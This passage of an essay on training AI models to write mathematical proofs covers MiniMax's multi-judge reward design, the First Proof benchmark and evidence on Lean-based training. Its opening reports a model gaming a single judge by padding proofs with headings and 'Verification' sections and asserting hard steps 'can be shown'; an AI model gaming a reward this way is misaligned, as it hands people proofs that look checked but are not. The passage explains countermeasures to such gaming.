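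An earlier attempt went wrong because the model learned what the judge rewarded. MiniMax used a single judge with a marking scheme, and the scores rose during training. But when the company rescored the proofs with an independent judge, the share with a high training score and a low independent score had grown from 2.9% to 8.0%. The visible proofs had also grown from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, and most now had numbered headings and a "Verification" section. In some, the model simply wrote at the hard points that the result "can be shown".

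An impressive heading can't persuade Lean to accept a missing step. For its next model, M3, MiniMax had to build defences that Lean provides more or less automatically:

1. Fixed rules give a score of 0 to abnormal outputs, such as excessively long proofs.
2. A model rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that style matters less.
3. Three differently configured judges score it from 0 to 1.
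4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

Taking the lowest score rejects more wrong proofs but also more correct ones. Suppose each of the three judges accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If the judges make their mistakes independently, all three accept 73% of the correct proofs but only 0.1% of the wrong ones. If the same tricks fool all three, they still accept 10% of the wrong ones, and training will tend to teach the model those tricks, so MiniMax also standardises the style and keeps watching for signs of gaming.

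The model can learn from scores between 0 and 1 even when every attempt fails, because a judge may give one failed attempt 0.2 and another 0.6, while Lean would reject both. But a small difference in scores may be due to chance, so MiniMax ignores groups of attempts whose scores are too close together.

M3 was also trained to find and repair errors in proofs. In the training on judging proofs, 70% of the reward depended on describing the mistakes correctly and 30% on the verdict, because a model could often guess the verdict from how a proof looked. A verifier reward for writing proofs gives no credit for explaining what went wrong.

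On a contest problem, M3 writes 32 proofs and judges each one four times. It then repairs or rewrites the most promising ones for up to ten rounds, and compares the finalists in pairs to choose one. With this procedure it scored above the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Olympiad and the 2026 United States Olympiad. Search matters here as much as it does in Lean, but choosing the final proof is harder, because a prover with Lean can submit any proof that passes, while M3 may pick a flawed proof even when it has a better one.

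MaxProof is good evidence that a model can learn to write Olympiad proofs without a formal checker supplying the reward. It doesn't show that formal training is useless, because MiniMax didn't train a comparable model with Lean. Formal proofs may also have helped indirectly, since the outside judges may have been trained on them by their developers. The result counts somewhat against Silver and Sutton's view that rewards should come from real consequences and not from opinions, because opinions were enough here, although MiniMax had to take great care to make them reliable.

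### Research problems with human referees

First Proof is a project by research mathematicians that tests AI on problems from their own work. The mathematicians have solved each problem but not published the solution, so it can't be in any model's training data. Systems answer in ordinary language, and experts grade the results.

According to The Sociable, public models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten problems in the February 2026 pilot round, but only two were correct. OpenAI tried an unreleased model and believed at least six of its solutions were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of them. Experts had also worked alongside the model.

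Later rounds had stricter rules. The table shows how many of the ten problems two systems solved in each. ProofCouncil, from an academic team, has several companies' models work on a problem together.

| Round | OpenAI's model alone | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 4 or 5 (ChatGPT-5.5 Pro) | 6 or 7 |
| October 2026 | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) | 9 |

The June figures come from Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and they are a range because a few proofs were borderline. For October, First Proof (2026) reports that thirty experts graded the anonymised answers and that a wrong answer scored worse than no answer. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Between them, the five systems solved all ten problems.

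The costs are a rough test of how far computing power explains the results. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra but cost about fifty times as much ($1,888 compared with $36). A third system, built on the open model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved nothing. More spending can improve a strong model's score, but here it didn't make up for a weaker model. These figures exclude the cost of training, and training may account for much of the difference between the models.

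The way the systems solve problems also supports the sceptics. Scientific American reports that in June one system used a strategy that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious to carry out. Models were also good at finding obscure results in the literature and trying well-known techniques in new places. These are real research skills, but they depend more on stamina and other people's ideas than on new concepts.

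The format also limits what First Proof can show. In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submitted the problems, each with a proof of at most 12 pages, so the AI systems did not have to choose a worthwhile question or work out whether it had a manageable answer. Explaining the answer remains a weakness. A third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores for exposition, and reviewers thought that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately. This is roughly what we would expect if proving is one part of mathematics.

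We can't learn much about formal reward from these results, because nobody outside the companies knows how they trained the models. But a checker could make grading easier. Thirty experts took two days to grade five systems' answers to ten problems. If the systems had answered in Lean, software could have checked the proofs, leaving the experts to check only that the formal statements were right.

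### Lean in the proofs of autumn 2026

A laboratory can use Lean to train a model, to give it feedback while it works on a problem, or to confirm a finished proof. The famous results of autumn 2026 are clear evidence only of the last use. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and another model put the proof into Lean afterwards. Moalla and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages during the work, so it involved a lot of search, whatever the agents had learned beforehand. The Lean version of Claude's Riemann hypothesis proof let other people confirm it, but doesn't show how Claude learned to find such an argument.

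Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said whether it used Lean's verdicts as a reward when training the models behind these proofs. The results show that AI can prove major theorems, but not how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning against a proof checker, so they neither confirm nor refute the view that formal reward produces reasoning.

### Whether formal training helps with ordinary mathematics

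If training against Lean teaches reasoning in general, it should also help a model solve problems in ordinary language. The best available evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who turned some of their problems into questions that don't involve Lean. Some were short-answer questions about the result of a calculation, and others were multiple-choice questions about which theorem or idea would be most useful for a proof. They gave both kinds to DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 at each stage of its training.

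| Version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Lean proofs | Short answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| After training on example proofs | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| The same model with tree search | 16.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

Formal training seemed to improve the model's calculations and damage its knowledge of which theorems are useful. The loss on multiple-choice questions came entirely from training on the example proofs, and the reward changed that score very little.

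The gain on short answers from reinforcement learning is also doubtful. The percentages fit a set of 81 questions, so the gain is about four more right answers. The scores in the last two rows differ by 5 points on both kinds of question, even though both rows use the same trained model and a search through Lean proofs shouldn't help with questions in ordinary language. That difference may therefore be chance, and the gain from reinforcement learning is no bigger.

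Goedel-Prover did much worse, answering only 4.9% of the short questions and about 20% of the multiple-choice ones. The sample question in Yuan and colleagues' paper has five options, so guessing would also score 20%. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have been trained so heavily to write Lean that it no longer answers ordinary questions properly. Yuan and colleagues also told models which theorem would help before asking for a Lean proof. The hint helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models but made two versions of Goedel-Prover substantially worse, which would be unlikely if those versions understood the subject.

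There is better evidence that skill in ordinary language helps with formal proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proves more theorems when it first explains its reasoning, and the general-purpose models in h1 now beat the specialists. The transfer was incomplete in 2025. Ren and colleagues chose 15 recent AIME problems. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that had planned proofs for DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training, answered eight correctly. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote valid proofs for six, even though it was given the answers and had 512 attempts at each problem. Proving an answer is a stricter test than finding it, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

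Researchers could measure what formal reward contributes by training two copies of one model with equal computing power, one on Lean's pass-or-fail results and the other on a learned judge's scores, and then testing both on new problems in ordinary language and in Lean. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.
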